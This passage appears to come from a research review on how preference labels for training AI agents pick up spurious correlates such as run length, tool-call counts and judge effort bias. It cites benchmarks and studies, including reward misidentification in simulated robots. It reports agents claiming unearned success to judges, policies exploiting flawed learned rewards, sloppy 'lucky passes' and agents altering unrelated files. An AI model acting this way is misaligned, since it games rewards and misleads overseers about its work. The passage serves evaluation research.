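In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared successful and failed runs of three agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a bug report from an open-source Python project and has to repair the code. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, on both the Lite and Verified versions of the benchmark. The gap was smallest for SWE-agent on Lite, where failed runs averaged 178 steps and successful runs 158 (a 12.6% difference), and largest for OpenHands on Verified, where the averages were 99 and 54 (82.5%). The step counts are high because the researchers counted each thought, action and result as a separate step.

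Failed runs also varied more in length. For the agent Prometheus on Lite, the standard deviation was 101 steps for failures and 35 for successes. Majgaonkar and colleagues infer that some failures end fairly quickly while others are long and unpredictable. A rule that prefers short runs would screen out only the long failures.

These averages combine all the tasks that an agent attempted. An agent fails more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks may take more steps whether or not it succeeds, so the gap could come from task difficulty rather than from differences between good and bad attempts.

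Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 runs from the public SWE-bench leaderboard in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. The runs came from 19 agents, which combined 14 language models with 8 frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its record). Almost every agent attempted all 500 tasks in the Verified set, so the researchers could hold either the agent or the task fixed.

The study compared each agent's failures with its own successes on other tasks. Failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Each result was significant at the 0.001 level in a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. This confirms the earlier finding on a much larger scale, but the comparison does not control for task difficulty.

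The relationship between length and success reversed when successful and failed runs were compared on the same task. Successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. The comparison covered 416 of the 500 tasks, because no agent solved 55 and every agent solved 29. Successful runs were longer on average in 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63%. The per-task differences in average length were checked with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks differences by size and tests whether positive or negative ones predominate. If length and success were unrelated within tasks, a difference this consistent would arise about twice in a billion trials.

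### How the length difference changes sign

An invented example with two tasks shows how both findings can be true.

| | Successes | Average steps | Failures | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Hard task | 20 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Both tasks together | 110 | 27.3 | 90 | 46.1 |

Successful runs are longer than failed runs on each task, by 5 steps on the easy one and 10 on the hard one. But most successes come from the easy task, where all runs are short, and most failures come from the hard task, where all runs are long. When the two tasks are combined, failures therefore average 19 steps longer than successes. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. In the real data, all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, which is a condition the reversal requires.

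Preference pairs compare runs at the same task, so the combined averages do not show which run in a pair tends to be longer. If a developer pairs every success with every failure on the same task, the easy task yields 900 pairs and the hard one 1,600, and the chosen run is 8.2 steps longer on average across all of them. A developer who saw only the combined averages might add a correction against short runs, which would make the bias toward long runs worse. The combined averages do matter for a scorer that learns to predict success or failure from single runs, because it could learn to associate long runs with failure.

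Holding the task fixed introduces a different problem, because the successes and failures then come from different agents. For example, a thorough agent and a hasty agent might each attempt the same task 100 times.

| | Successes | Average steps | Failures | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough agent | 80 | 50 | 20 | 55 |
| Hasty agent | 30 | 30 | 70 | 35 |
| Both agents together | 110 | 44.5 | 90 | 39.4 |

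The combined averages are close to those Mehtiyev and Assunção measured, yet each agent's failures are 5 steps longer than its successes. Their result is therefore compatible with failures being either longer or shorter than successes in pairs from a single agent.

The sign of the length correlate can thus depend on how developers form pairs. If they draw the two runs from a pool of different models, as Plaut did with 27, and label by success, the coding data suggest that the chosen run will more often be the longer one. If they sample both runs from the agent in training, as is usual, the sign is unknown. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so their data contain no pairs from the same agent on the same task.

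### Repeated runs by one agent on one task

Answering the question requires several runs by the same agent at the same task, with mixed results. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyses such data from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software, such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with all three runs, 1,485 had only failures, 286 had only successes, and 515 (22.5%) had a mix of both.

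For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by the model family under examination. A run's overlap with this list is the number of tools in both, divided by the number in either. Within the mixed combinations, successful runs had an overlap 0.060 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than failed runs by the same model at the same task. The gap was still 0.053 after adjusting for the number of turns, so length explains little of it. The analysis uses length only for this adjustment and does not show whether successful runs were longer or shorter.

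Tool choice correlates fairly weakly with success. The successful runs had the higher overlap in 59.8% of the mixed combinations. Lee argues that departures from the usual tools cause failure, partly because one unusual call makes another more likely. However, successful and failed runs hardly differed in overlap during their first half, and most of the gap appeared near the end. A run that gets stuck may never reach the tools needed for the last stage of a task, so low overlap could partly result from failure. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor could affect both overlap and success, and proposes an experiment to test this.

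Mixed outcomes are also the minority in two other papers. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran one coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. The agent succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28, so only the other 45 (30%) can supply a pair with one success and one failure. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, 28.0% of model-task combinations had mixed outcomes within the first three attempts. If pairs are labeled by success, an agent's own pairs therefore come mainly from tasks that are moderately difficult for it. As the agent improves, this set of tasks changes, and the correlates in its training pairs may change too.

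Public data could show whether successful or failed runs are longer in these pairs. The Toolathlon logs are available, and Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, released 1,815 coding runs by eight models on 47 tasks, an average of almost five runs per model and task. For each model and task with both successes and failures, the length difference would be the average length of the successes minus that of the failures.

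### Why some failures are long and others short

Longer runs succeed less often among agents that search the web, as they do among coding agents, when runs on different tasks are pooled. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a standard agent built on a DeepSeek model answered difficult research questions, succeeding in 97.2% of runs with 1 to 20 actions and 14.1% of runs with 61 to 100. The paper warns that these groups contain different tasks, so the figures reflect difficulty as well as behaviour. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline for nine models on office tasks, again without matching the tasks.

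Failed runs can instead be shorter than successful ones when a single mistake ends the run. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had language models cross a frozen lake, an 8-by-8 grid where stepping into a hole is fatal. In one condition, the models received notes about which squares were safe, but some of the notes were out of date. Fatal runs in this condition averaged 8.5 steps for GPT-4o and 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while their successful runs averaged about 14.5. The start and the goal are in opposite corners, so a successful run takes at least 14 moves, but an agent that trusts a wrong note can fall into a hole much sooner.

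Without any notes, Claude's fatal runs averaged 16.1 steps, slightly more than its successful ones. The model and the type of task were the same, so the kind of failure determined whether failed runs were longer or shorter than successful ones. Careless deletion in the disk-space task resembles the short failures on the lake, since the harmful action can come within a few steps. A shortcut that favours short runs would be most dangerous for mistakes of this kind.

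Much of the length of a failed run comes from the agent continuing after the mistake that decided the outcome. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by 21 combinations of model and framework on command-line tasks. In failed runs, the median position of that mistake was step 7, but the median length was 27 steps. The study also identified the point after which it observed no successful recovery, and only 18% of failed runs ended soon after it. In another 24%, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 further steps, and in 15% it repeated the same unsuccessful approach.

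A limit on the number of steps accounts for part of the difference in length between successful and failed runs. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) found that, in a sample of 120 runs, the program-repair agent RepairAgent averaged 22 rounds of thought and action when it succeeded and 40 when it failed. Its limit was 40 rounds, so nearly all its failed runs must have reached the limit. A different limit would have produced a different gap, even for an equally capable agent. On the office tasks of Ranaldi and colleagues, raising the limit from 30 to 50 steps increased the success rates of the six retested models by at most 1.9 percentage points, and the extra steps mostly made failed runs longer.

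Models also differ in how soon they stop. In *ScienceIDE*, Haiku's failed attempts lasted 7.7 minutes on average, and it never ran out of time. Qwen's failed attempts averaged 48.5 minutes, and it exhausted its budget in 37.3% of all its attempts. Pairing a success with one of Haiku's failures would probably teach a different preference about length than pairing the same success with one of Qwen's.

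The unit of length also matters. Bouzenia and Pradel found that OpenHands's failures tended to take more rounds, while its successes used more input tokens. Correcting for rounds could therefore leave a difference in tokens unchanged or even enlarge it. This finding rests on only about 10 successful runs, so it shows that the two measures can disagree but not how often.

### Tool use and validation

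A run's length is a poor guide to what the agent did. In one example from Mehtiyev and Assunção, two agents with the same framework attempted the same one-line repair. The agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 37 actions. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked the result several times. The agent built on GPT-4 failed after 36 actions, in which it made many edits, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

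To compare such patterns across all 19 agents, the researchers classified each step by both the action and the reply. A test that passed and a test that failed received different codes, for example, as did a clean edit and an edit that caused a syntax error. They then measured how three habits correlated with the share of tasks an agent solved, using rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

- Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (0.68).
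- Agents that spent more of their first 10 steps on edits solved fewer (−0.78).
- Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, such as running tests, solved more (0.50).

An agent built on the Doubao model was an exception to the validation result. It solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation. The researchers suggest that a strong enough model can write correct repairs without testing them.

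These correlations compare different agents, and each agent's habits hardly changed from task to task. Claude 3 Opus began editing at once on every task, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about step 9 or 10. The better agents tended to read before editing, but the results don't show that a given agent does better when it reads for longer. In pairs drawn from many models, a late first edit would partly indicate a stronger model, so it could correlate with the preference label even if the developers wanted to teach something unrelated. In pairs from one agent, the timing of the first edit would probably vary too little to have much effect.

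Bouzenia and Pradel found that 11.3% of actions in RepairAgent's failed runs repeated the previous action unchanged, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs. The agent also ignored the result of its last action more often when it failed, in 6.5% of cases compared with 0.9%. Lee, by contrast, found that agents retried the same tool after about 47% of errors whether or not the run eventually succeeded. A simple count of repeated calls would mix retries after errors, which can be sensible if the error was temporary, with repeats of actions whose results are already known, which usually achieve nothing.

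Counting errors would not reliably identify the better run either. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error appeared at nearly the same rate in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But the agent responded to at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones, counting only the period before recovery became impossible. Recovery takes extra steps and tool calls, so a model that has learned to prefer fewer of them would penalise useful work as well as wasted work.

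### Success through trial and error

Sahoo and colleagues estimated how often coding agents pass the tests despite poor work. They classified each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. To assess a run, they merged several other runs that had succeeded at the same task into a graph of known ways to solve it. They scored the run on features such as its overlap with the graph and whether its stages followed a sensible order.

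Of 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) received the highest grade, 785 (69.1%) were solid but imperfect, and 122 (10.7%) scored so low that the researchers called them "Lucky Passes". They sorted these 122 runs into five groups:

| Type of lucky pass | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 34.4% |
| Partial repair that the tests did not expose | 41 | 33.6% |
| Short run without verification | 19 | 15.6% |
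| Valid but unusual approach | 15 | 12.3% |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 4.1% |

The 15 runs with a valid but unusual approach probably don't belong among the poor ones. Without them, the share falls to 9.4%. The estimate also depends on the cutoff, which the researchers set at the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot sample. That is a reasonable convention, but a run just below the cutoff is not clearly worse than one just above it. Seven annotators, two of them language models, checked the classification of actions and agreed closely. Their agreement supports the labels for individual actions, but it doesn't establish that a whole run deserves to be called lucky.

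The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% of successful runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.3% of its attempts, but 18.7% of its successes were lucky, and a disproportionate number of those were short and unverified. Sahoo and colleagues point out that several collections of training runs keep every run that passed the tests, so the quality of these collections depends on which models produced the runs. Filtering runs by length would not remove the lucky passes, because some are very short and others very long.

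Agents that operate graphical interfaces can also succeed without working smoothly. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), 51% of 1,294 successful runs contained at least one deviation from the expected path or one unproductive loop. The study also compared pairs of models that had performed equally well on the same task with the same instructions. One of its measures of stability differed by at least 0.2 in 53% of the successful pairs and 60% of the failed ones. Success cannot explain these differences because both sides of each pair had the same outcome, so same-outcome pairs are a possible remedy for spurious correlates.

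An agent can complete its task and still damage other files. Ranaldi and colleagues checked whether agents completed office tasks and, separately, whether they left all unrelated files unchanged. In one run, an agent had to mark a building case as expired in the current register of deadlines. It first changed an outdated copy by mistake, then made the correct entry in the current register, and passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 59.3% of the tasks, but only 49.2% without altering an unrelated file, so about 17% of its completed runs included an unwanted change. For the three smallest models, the proportion was about half. If completion alone had determined the label, any of these runs could have been the preferred run in a pair.

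## Tests of judges and reward models on pairs of agent runs

A program can label a run only if it can check the result. For everything else, such as whether the agent took needless risks, developers rely on people, judges or reward models, and a judge's preferences then affect the training pairs. Researchers can measure these preferences using pairs where they already know which run is better.

### How Plan-RewardBench controls its pairs

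Plan-RewardBench, the collection by Wang and colleagues, contains 1,171 pairs in four families:

- **Complex planning (484 pairs).** The request has several parts. The better run completes them with the right tools and without redundant calls.
- **Error recovery (361 pairs).** A tool fails or returns nothing. The better run finds the cause and changes its approach.
- **Tool irrelevance or unavailability (275 pairs).** No available tool helps. The better run answers directly or admits the limitation.
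- **Safety refusal (51 pairs).** The user makes a harmful request, sometimes after many harmless ones. The better run refuses promptly.

About 70% of the runs come from agents working normally, with several models attempting each task under different prompts and settings. Another 22% are copies of high-scoring runs in which a language model has introduced one flaw, such as relying on a constraint that the user has since changed. The language model is allowed to rewrite only the agent's visible text, so the tool calls and their outputs stay the same. When the benchmark pairs one of these copies with its original, a judge therefore cannot find the better run by counting calls. Fixed rules produce the other 8%, for instance by inserting a needless call or repeating a failed one.

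Wang and colleagues also balanced the pairs by length and by the share of text that comes from tools. After three judges scored the runs, another judge compared the two runs in each pair directly, and the researchers kept only the pairs where this comparison confirmed the label. The agreement of 0.71 to 0.86 between the two human annotators shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it is only indirect evidence that they would agree with the benchmark's labels.

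Each judge evaluated every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and its score is the average across both orders. The lengths below are mean tokens per run, including tool descriptions.

| Group | Pairs | Chosen | Rejected | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one request, easy | 144 | 1,186 | 1,247 | 84.6% (Qwen-Plus) |
| Planning, one request, hard | 158 | 4,340 | 4,355 | 74.8% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) |
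| Planning, several requests, easy | 109 | 3,405 | 3,431 | 75.0% (Qwen3-4B) |
| Planning, several requests, hard | 73 | 6,523 | 6,554 | 68.8% (Qwen-Plus) |
| Error recovery | 361 | 4,545 | 4,462 | 75.4% (Skywork-Reward-V2) |
| Tool irrelevance | 275 | 1,363 | 1,358 | 75.6% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Safety refusal | 51 | 1,219 | 2,233 | 84.8% (GPT-5) |

In six of the seven groups, the average lengths differ by about 5% or less. Individual pairs can still differ a lot, but a rule that always picked the shorter or the longer run would probably score near 50% in these groups. The exception is safety refusal, where always picking the shorter run would probably work well and a judge that favored long runs would do badly. General judges scored between 40.7% and 84.8% on refusals, and ordinary reward models between 49% and 59%. With only 51 pairs, the sampling error is about 7 percentage points, so most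 of the reward models' scores are indistinguishable from guessing. A low score could come from a poor grasp of safety or from a bias toward long runs. Measuring the accuracy of a rule based only on length would help separate these two causes.

### Accuracy, and how it falls with length

Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators: 12 general language models used as judges and 9 reward models, 3 of which write out a comparison before choosing. Qwen-Plus had the best average over the seven groups, at 69.96%, and a conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters came close, at 69.21%. No evaluator was best at everything. GPT-5 led on refusals but scored 45.8% on the hardest planning pairs, below chance.

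Four of the judges (Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5) also produced or edited runs for the benchmark, and several others belong to the same model families. Wang and colleagues used separate models to produce the runs and to assign the labels, but they did not exclude the producers from the models they tested. Some judges may therefore have compared runs in their own style, and the effect on their scores is unknown.

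Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. Judges that read both runs at once declined most steeply, probably because reading two runs doubles the amount of text. The longest single run has 29,622 tokens and the averages are far lower, so few pairs can exceed 32,000. The number of turns had a milder effect. On runs of more than 30 turns, judges still picked the better run 65.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for reward models that score each run separately.

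Newer judges may cope better with long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several on a benchmark that pairs two replies to a question about a long text. GPT-5.6's score stayed at about 81% from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, although the longest group had only 17 pairs. Reading one long document is easier in some ways than following two long records of actions, so this result doesn't establish how well GPT-5.6 would judge agent runs.

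### Effort bias

Wang and colleagues also read through the judges' mistakes. When a task needed no tools, judges often preferred a run with needless calls to one that answered directly, a pattern the researchers call effort bias. In error recovery, judges gave credit for a retry even if the agent had repeated the failed call unchanged. In long safety cases, they tended to excuse a violation at the end if many helpful turns came before it. Weaker judges also favoured runs that completed the user's original request even though the user had since changed it.

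Wang and colleagues describe these mistakes qualitatively, and do not report how often each one occurred or compare judges on pairs that differ only in the number of calls. In each mistake, the judge rewards visible activity, but the benchmark's criteria penalize unnecessary calls. One or two redundant calls in a planning task lower a run's score from 5 to 4, and a needless call in a tool-irrelevance task lowers it to 3.

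A judge's overall accuracy does not reveal such a bias. Suppose that the better run makes more tool calls in half of the pairs and fewer in the other half. Two invented judges could then have the same accuracy:

| | Random errors | Effort bias |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the better run has more calls | 70% | 95% |
| Correct when the better run has fewer calls | 70% | 45% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% |
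| Picks the run with more calls | 50% | 75% |

Now fit a Bradley-Terry model to the second judge's labels. Let $q$ be what being the better run adds to the log-odds of winning, and let $c$ be what having more calls adds. The two accuracies give

$$q+c=\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=2.94,\qquad q-c=\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55}=-0.20$$

so $q=1.37$ and $c=1.57$. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to value extra calls more than quality. For the judge with random errors, $q=0.85$ and $c=0$. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the better run has more calls and pairs in which it has fewer would expose the difference, and the public data of Plan-RewardBench would allow it.

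Effort bias can also produce correct labels for the wrong reason. In the second disk-space pair, where the careful run takes 20 steps and the careless one takes 4, a judge that favors runs with more steps would choose the careful run. The same judge might choose a careless run of 30 steps over a careful run of 12.

### Padded answers and traces with the same result

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines a test for length preference that appends redundant repeated steps to a correct run and records how often a judge prefers the padded copy. The test needs no human labels because the original is better by construction. The paper's eight other edits damage the run, for example by changing an argument, inventing a tool call or cutting the run off halfway.

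KC reports no measurements from the padded-steps test, and the agent tasks supplied with it are hand-made demonstrations. Its published figures come from the matching test on text answers, in which the worse answer is the better one with part of it repeated. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the longer answer in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25.0% in Hindi. Each figure is based on 10 original answers and 40 comparisons, so the English result is 3 comparisons out of 40. The padding was also slight, since the formula as printed adds only one repeated sentence at both settings used.

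This judge therefore showed little preference for length itself, at least when the extra text was obvious repetition. Needless tool calls are harder to dismiss, because each one returns new text and can look like diligence. However, reversing the order of the two answers changed the judge's verdict on 37% of the English items.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined length in 600 pairs of written solutions to mathematics problems. In each pair, both solutions were correct or both were wrong. The solutions came from two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one that had first learned to compare pairs of solutions and one that had standard training. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged each pair eight times, and the researchers accepted a verdict if at least five judgments agreed. This left 434 pairs, of which 247 had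 a winner.

Length was associated with opposite results depending on whether both solutions were correct or both were wrong. When the first model's solution was much longer, it won 20.0% of the time if both were correct and 96.2% of the time if both were wrong. Overall, length seemed to matter little. The winning solution was the longer one in 47.9% of the first model's wins and 42.1% of the second's.

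Li and colleagues conclude that the judge was responding to quality, not length. In the pairs with two wrong answers, the shorter solution often ended in "I don't know" or a forced guess, while the longer one was a real attempt. Among correct solutions, extra length usually meant wandering. The pattern for correct solutions does not depend on which model wrote the longer one, since the first model won 82.7% of the time when its solution was much shorter. The 96.2% figure is harder to interpret because it covers only one model's longer solutions, so length is mixed with other differences between the two models.

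The judge was instructed to consider efficiency, so its preference for shorter solutions among correct ones was partly intended. Its preference for longer solutions among wrong ones is harder to defend. In a separate check against three human experts, the judge tended to pick a winner between two wrong solutions that the experts called equally bad. It matched the experts' majority verdict on 65% of the pairs that had one.

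Even so, a model trained on these labels could learn a preference about length, whatever the judge's reasons were. If the pattern holds for agents, an agent would learn to be brief from pairs of successful runs and to keep going from pairs of failed runs. Length would then still correlate with preference after matching runs on outcome, negatively among successful runs and positively among failed ones. However, Li and colleagues studied mathematics without tools, where a long wrong proof can't do the damage that an agent can do by keeping going.

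Their judge also picked the solution shown second in 151 of the 247 decided pairs, or 61%. Randomizing the order turns this preference into noise, but always putting the expert's run second would give the expert's style a systematic advantage.

### Judges that see the outcome and miss the process

A judge cannot reward a careful process if its input leaves that process out. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a test of this around a simulated customer-support desk. The agent should verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the customer is eligible before paying a refund. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones, each by changing one thing in a correct run and replaying the rest.

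In one of the six faults, the agent skips the eligibility check. If the customer is entitled to a full refund, the agent still pays the right amount and sends the same reply. This closely resembles the disk-space task, where the result is also fine but the required check is missing.

Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the customer's request and the reply therefore received identical text for the faulty runs and the correct originals. It flagged both equally often, at rates between 34% and 76% depending on the fault. Mohammadi subtracts one rate from the other, which gives zero for these faults.

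The same model did much better when it was shown every step and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 runs with an unchanged reply and none of the 100 correct runs. When it was shown every step but asked only about the reply, the difference between the two flagging rates fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Showing a judge the whole run is therefore not enough if the question directs it to the outcome. Model quality also matters, since a judge with 8 billion parameters that was told to check each step flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all of the correct ones.

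The judge that checked each step was weaker at catching faults in the reply. When the fault was an invented promise added to the reply, the difference in rates was only 0.18. Mohammadi's runs are also scripted, with one fault each, and real runs are messier. Even so, a judge that reads only final replies cannot distinguish two runs that differ in a check it doesn't see, so its preference label depends on whatever differs in the replies.

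### Evidence from real web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs by four web agents. Experts had labelled each run for success, unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and unproductive repetition. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed according to the experts. The judges scored one run at a time, so these figures don't measure preferences directly, though a developer could use such scores to form pairs.

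Judges made many of their errors by believing the agent. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, a user asked an agent to buy cereal, the agent only put it in the cart, and the judge reported a purchase. Labels from such judges would reward confident claims of success, a spurious correlate that an agent can easily learn to produce.

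These errors also varied by agent. On one set of tasks, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. A judge based on GPT-4o estimated 50.0% and 52.6%, which reverses their ranking. In pairs drawn from both agents, the judge's labels would tend to favour Qwen2.5-VL's style of working for reasons unrelated to success.

Side effects were the hardest to judge. In tests of a GPT-4o mini judge with four kinds of input, the experts found side effects in between 6.5% and 7.2% of the runs it flagged for them. Subramanian later used a sample of 292 of the runs, and 19 of those (6.5%) had side effects, so flagging runs at random would have given about the same precision.

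Subramanian found newer judges much better at recognising success. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 had precision of 77% to 89%, though they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. When one successful and one failed run were drawn at random from the sample, Opus 5.5 scored the successful run higher 93% of the time. On side effects, the judges had F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of cases found, of 27% to 34%. Flagging every run would score about 12%, so the judges had limited skill. They detected repetition well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%.

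That last result seems hard to reconcile with the credit judges gave blind retries in Plan-RewardBench. The newer judges may be better, or the difference may come from the question. Subramanian asked directly whether the agent had repeated itself, while a judge comparing two runs has to decide how much repetition matters.

Step-by-step judgments have their own errors. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (*Counsel*, 2026) asked people to review the errors that judges had flagged in runs on customer-support and data-science tasks. For the strongest judge, reviewers agreed with the location of about 88% of the flagged errors but with the explanation of only about 65%. The reviewers looked only at flagged errors, so the study doesn't show how many errors the judges missed.

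Programs that check results can also introduce a spurious correlate. For one question about national parks, a checker accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence. In the study by Lù and colleagues, checkers of this kind recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. When such a checker supplies the labels, terse final answers have an advantage unrelated to the quality of the work.

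### The direction depends on who labels

Judges can favour more activity where success labels favour less. Success labels themselves point both ways, since Majgaonkar and colleagues found failed coding runs longer on average, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found successful ones longer when different agents attempted the same task. The tests of judges and checkers add several more combinations:

| Source of the label | What it compared or checked | What the label favoured |
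|---|---|---|
| Judges in Wang and colleagues | Runs at tasks that need no tool | More tool calls (no counts) |
| Judges in Wang and colleagues | Runs in which a call failed | Retries, even useless ones (no counts) |
| Judge in KC | A text answer and a padded copy | Rarely the longer answer |
| Judge in Li and colleagues | Two correct solutions | The shorter solution |
| Judge in Li and colleagues | Two wrong solutions | The longer solution |
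| Exact-match checker in Lù and colleagues | Answers by web agents | Terse final answers |

Chat data are another reason to expect judges to favor elaborate text. On a benchmark of chat replies, Subramanian found that judges were more accurate when the better reply was the more elaborate one than when the worse reply was. The gap was 11 percentage points for GPT-5.6, 19 for Haiku 5.5, and between 13 and 33 for 14 cheaper models that return a probability without writing out any reasoning.

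A training set can contain opposing correlates if its labels come from more than one source. Suppose a developer ranks successful runs above failed ones, then asks a judge to choose between pairs of successful runs. If the failures are mostly long, stalled runs, the first set of labels favours shorter runs. The judge's labels favour more active runs if it has an effort bias. The average difference in length between chosen and rejected runs could then be close to zero, but a model that can tell the two kinds of pair apart could still learn both shortcuts. Checking the correlation between length and preference separately for each source of labels would reveal the opposing correlates, which a check on the whole set could miss.

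### From a biased judge to a biased agent

None of these tests trained an agent on the judge's mistakes. A judge's bias creates a correlate in the training data only if the paired runs differ in the feature the judge favors, so it would have little effect on pairs from an agent whose runs at a given task are all similar. The invented judge with an effort bias is right in 70% of pairs overall, but when both runs make the same number of calls, only $q$ affects its choice and its accuracy rises to $\sigma(1.37)$, or 80%. Wang and colleagues chose their test pairs to be confusing, so error rates in ordinary training data may be lower.

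A flawed judge can still help select better runs. Wang and colleagues had a fixed agent attempt each task in a separate tool-use benchmark four times, then had different evaluators choose one of the four runs. Random choice scored 49.3, and perfect choice would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus's choices scored 55.1, achieving about half of the possible gain over random choice, even though its accuracy on Plan-RewardBench was only 70%. The experiment measured success but not whether the selected runs were longer or used more tools, so Qwen-Plus could have improved the score while still being biased toward such runs.

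A length preference deliberately built into training does seem to affect how long an agent's runs are. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) presents a training method that favors shorter runs for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The paper compares it with another method on tasks where both trained agents and the original model had the same outcome, so differences in success could not explain the result. Successful runs shortened from 9.13 to 8.19 steps on average and failed runs from 29.87 to 26.72, about 10% in each case. The effect varied by application, and successful runs in the media player VLC became clearly longer.

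## Simulated control tasks: what happens when a confounded reward is optimised

To show that a spurious correlate harms an agent, researchers need to know what the agent should have learned. Simulated robots and games make this possible, because a program computes the true reward at every step. Researchers can hide that reward from the learner, use it to label pairs of runs, and then score the agent trained on those labels against it.

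*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that preferences alone could train agents in such environments. People compared clips one to two seconds long, a network learned a reward from their choices, and an agent trained on the predicted reward while people continued to compare its newest clips. These ongoing comparisons kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Evidence of such exploitation remained mostly anecdotal until 2022.

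### High accuracy and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study. It has three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers did the following:

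1. They trained an expert on the true reward and recorded runs in which it acted at random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time.
2. They compared every pair among 324 runs and chose the one with the higher true reward. This gave $324\times323/2=52{,}326$ pairs with no labelling errors.
3. They fitted a small neural network that scores each step, using the Bradley-Terry model on the summed scores.
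4. They trained a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, on the network's reward for a million steps.

The accuracy figures below come from 1,770 pairs built from 60 further runs. Success rates are averages over three repetitions.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
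| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The low success came from a fault in the learned reward rather than a failure to optimise it. Tien and colleagues computed the learned reward for both policies, and in every task the policy that did badly received more of it than the policy that did well: 45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher, 277 against 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 against 10.3 in Itch Scratching.

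Larger data sets gave mixed results. The success rate in Feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with 52,326, while Itch Scratching stayed near zero. In Reacher, increasing the number of pairs from 7,140 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, but the policy's average true reward fell from −11.9 to −42.7.

The running robot HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 pairs or more, the learned reward scored the good policy about as high as the other policy, or higher. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

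### The shortcuts in the learned rewards

In Feeding, one input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, with a sign that showed whether it was in front or behind. In most training runs, the spoon approached from the front, where the number was negative and rose towards zero as the spoon got closer. The network learned to reward an increase in the number instead of a decrease in its absolute value. Both rules reward the same movement until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head.

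The true reward depends on distance, so the network had the right input but learned the wrong function of it. Signed position still fits the definition of a spurious correlate, because if two runs end equally far from the mouth, nobody has a reason to prefer the one that ends behind the head.

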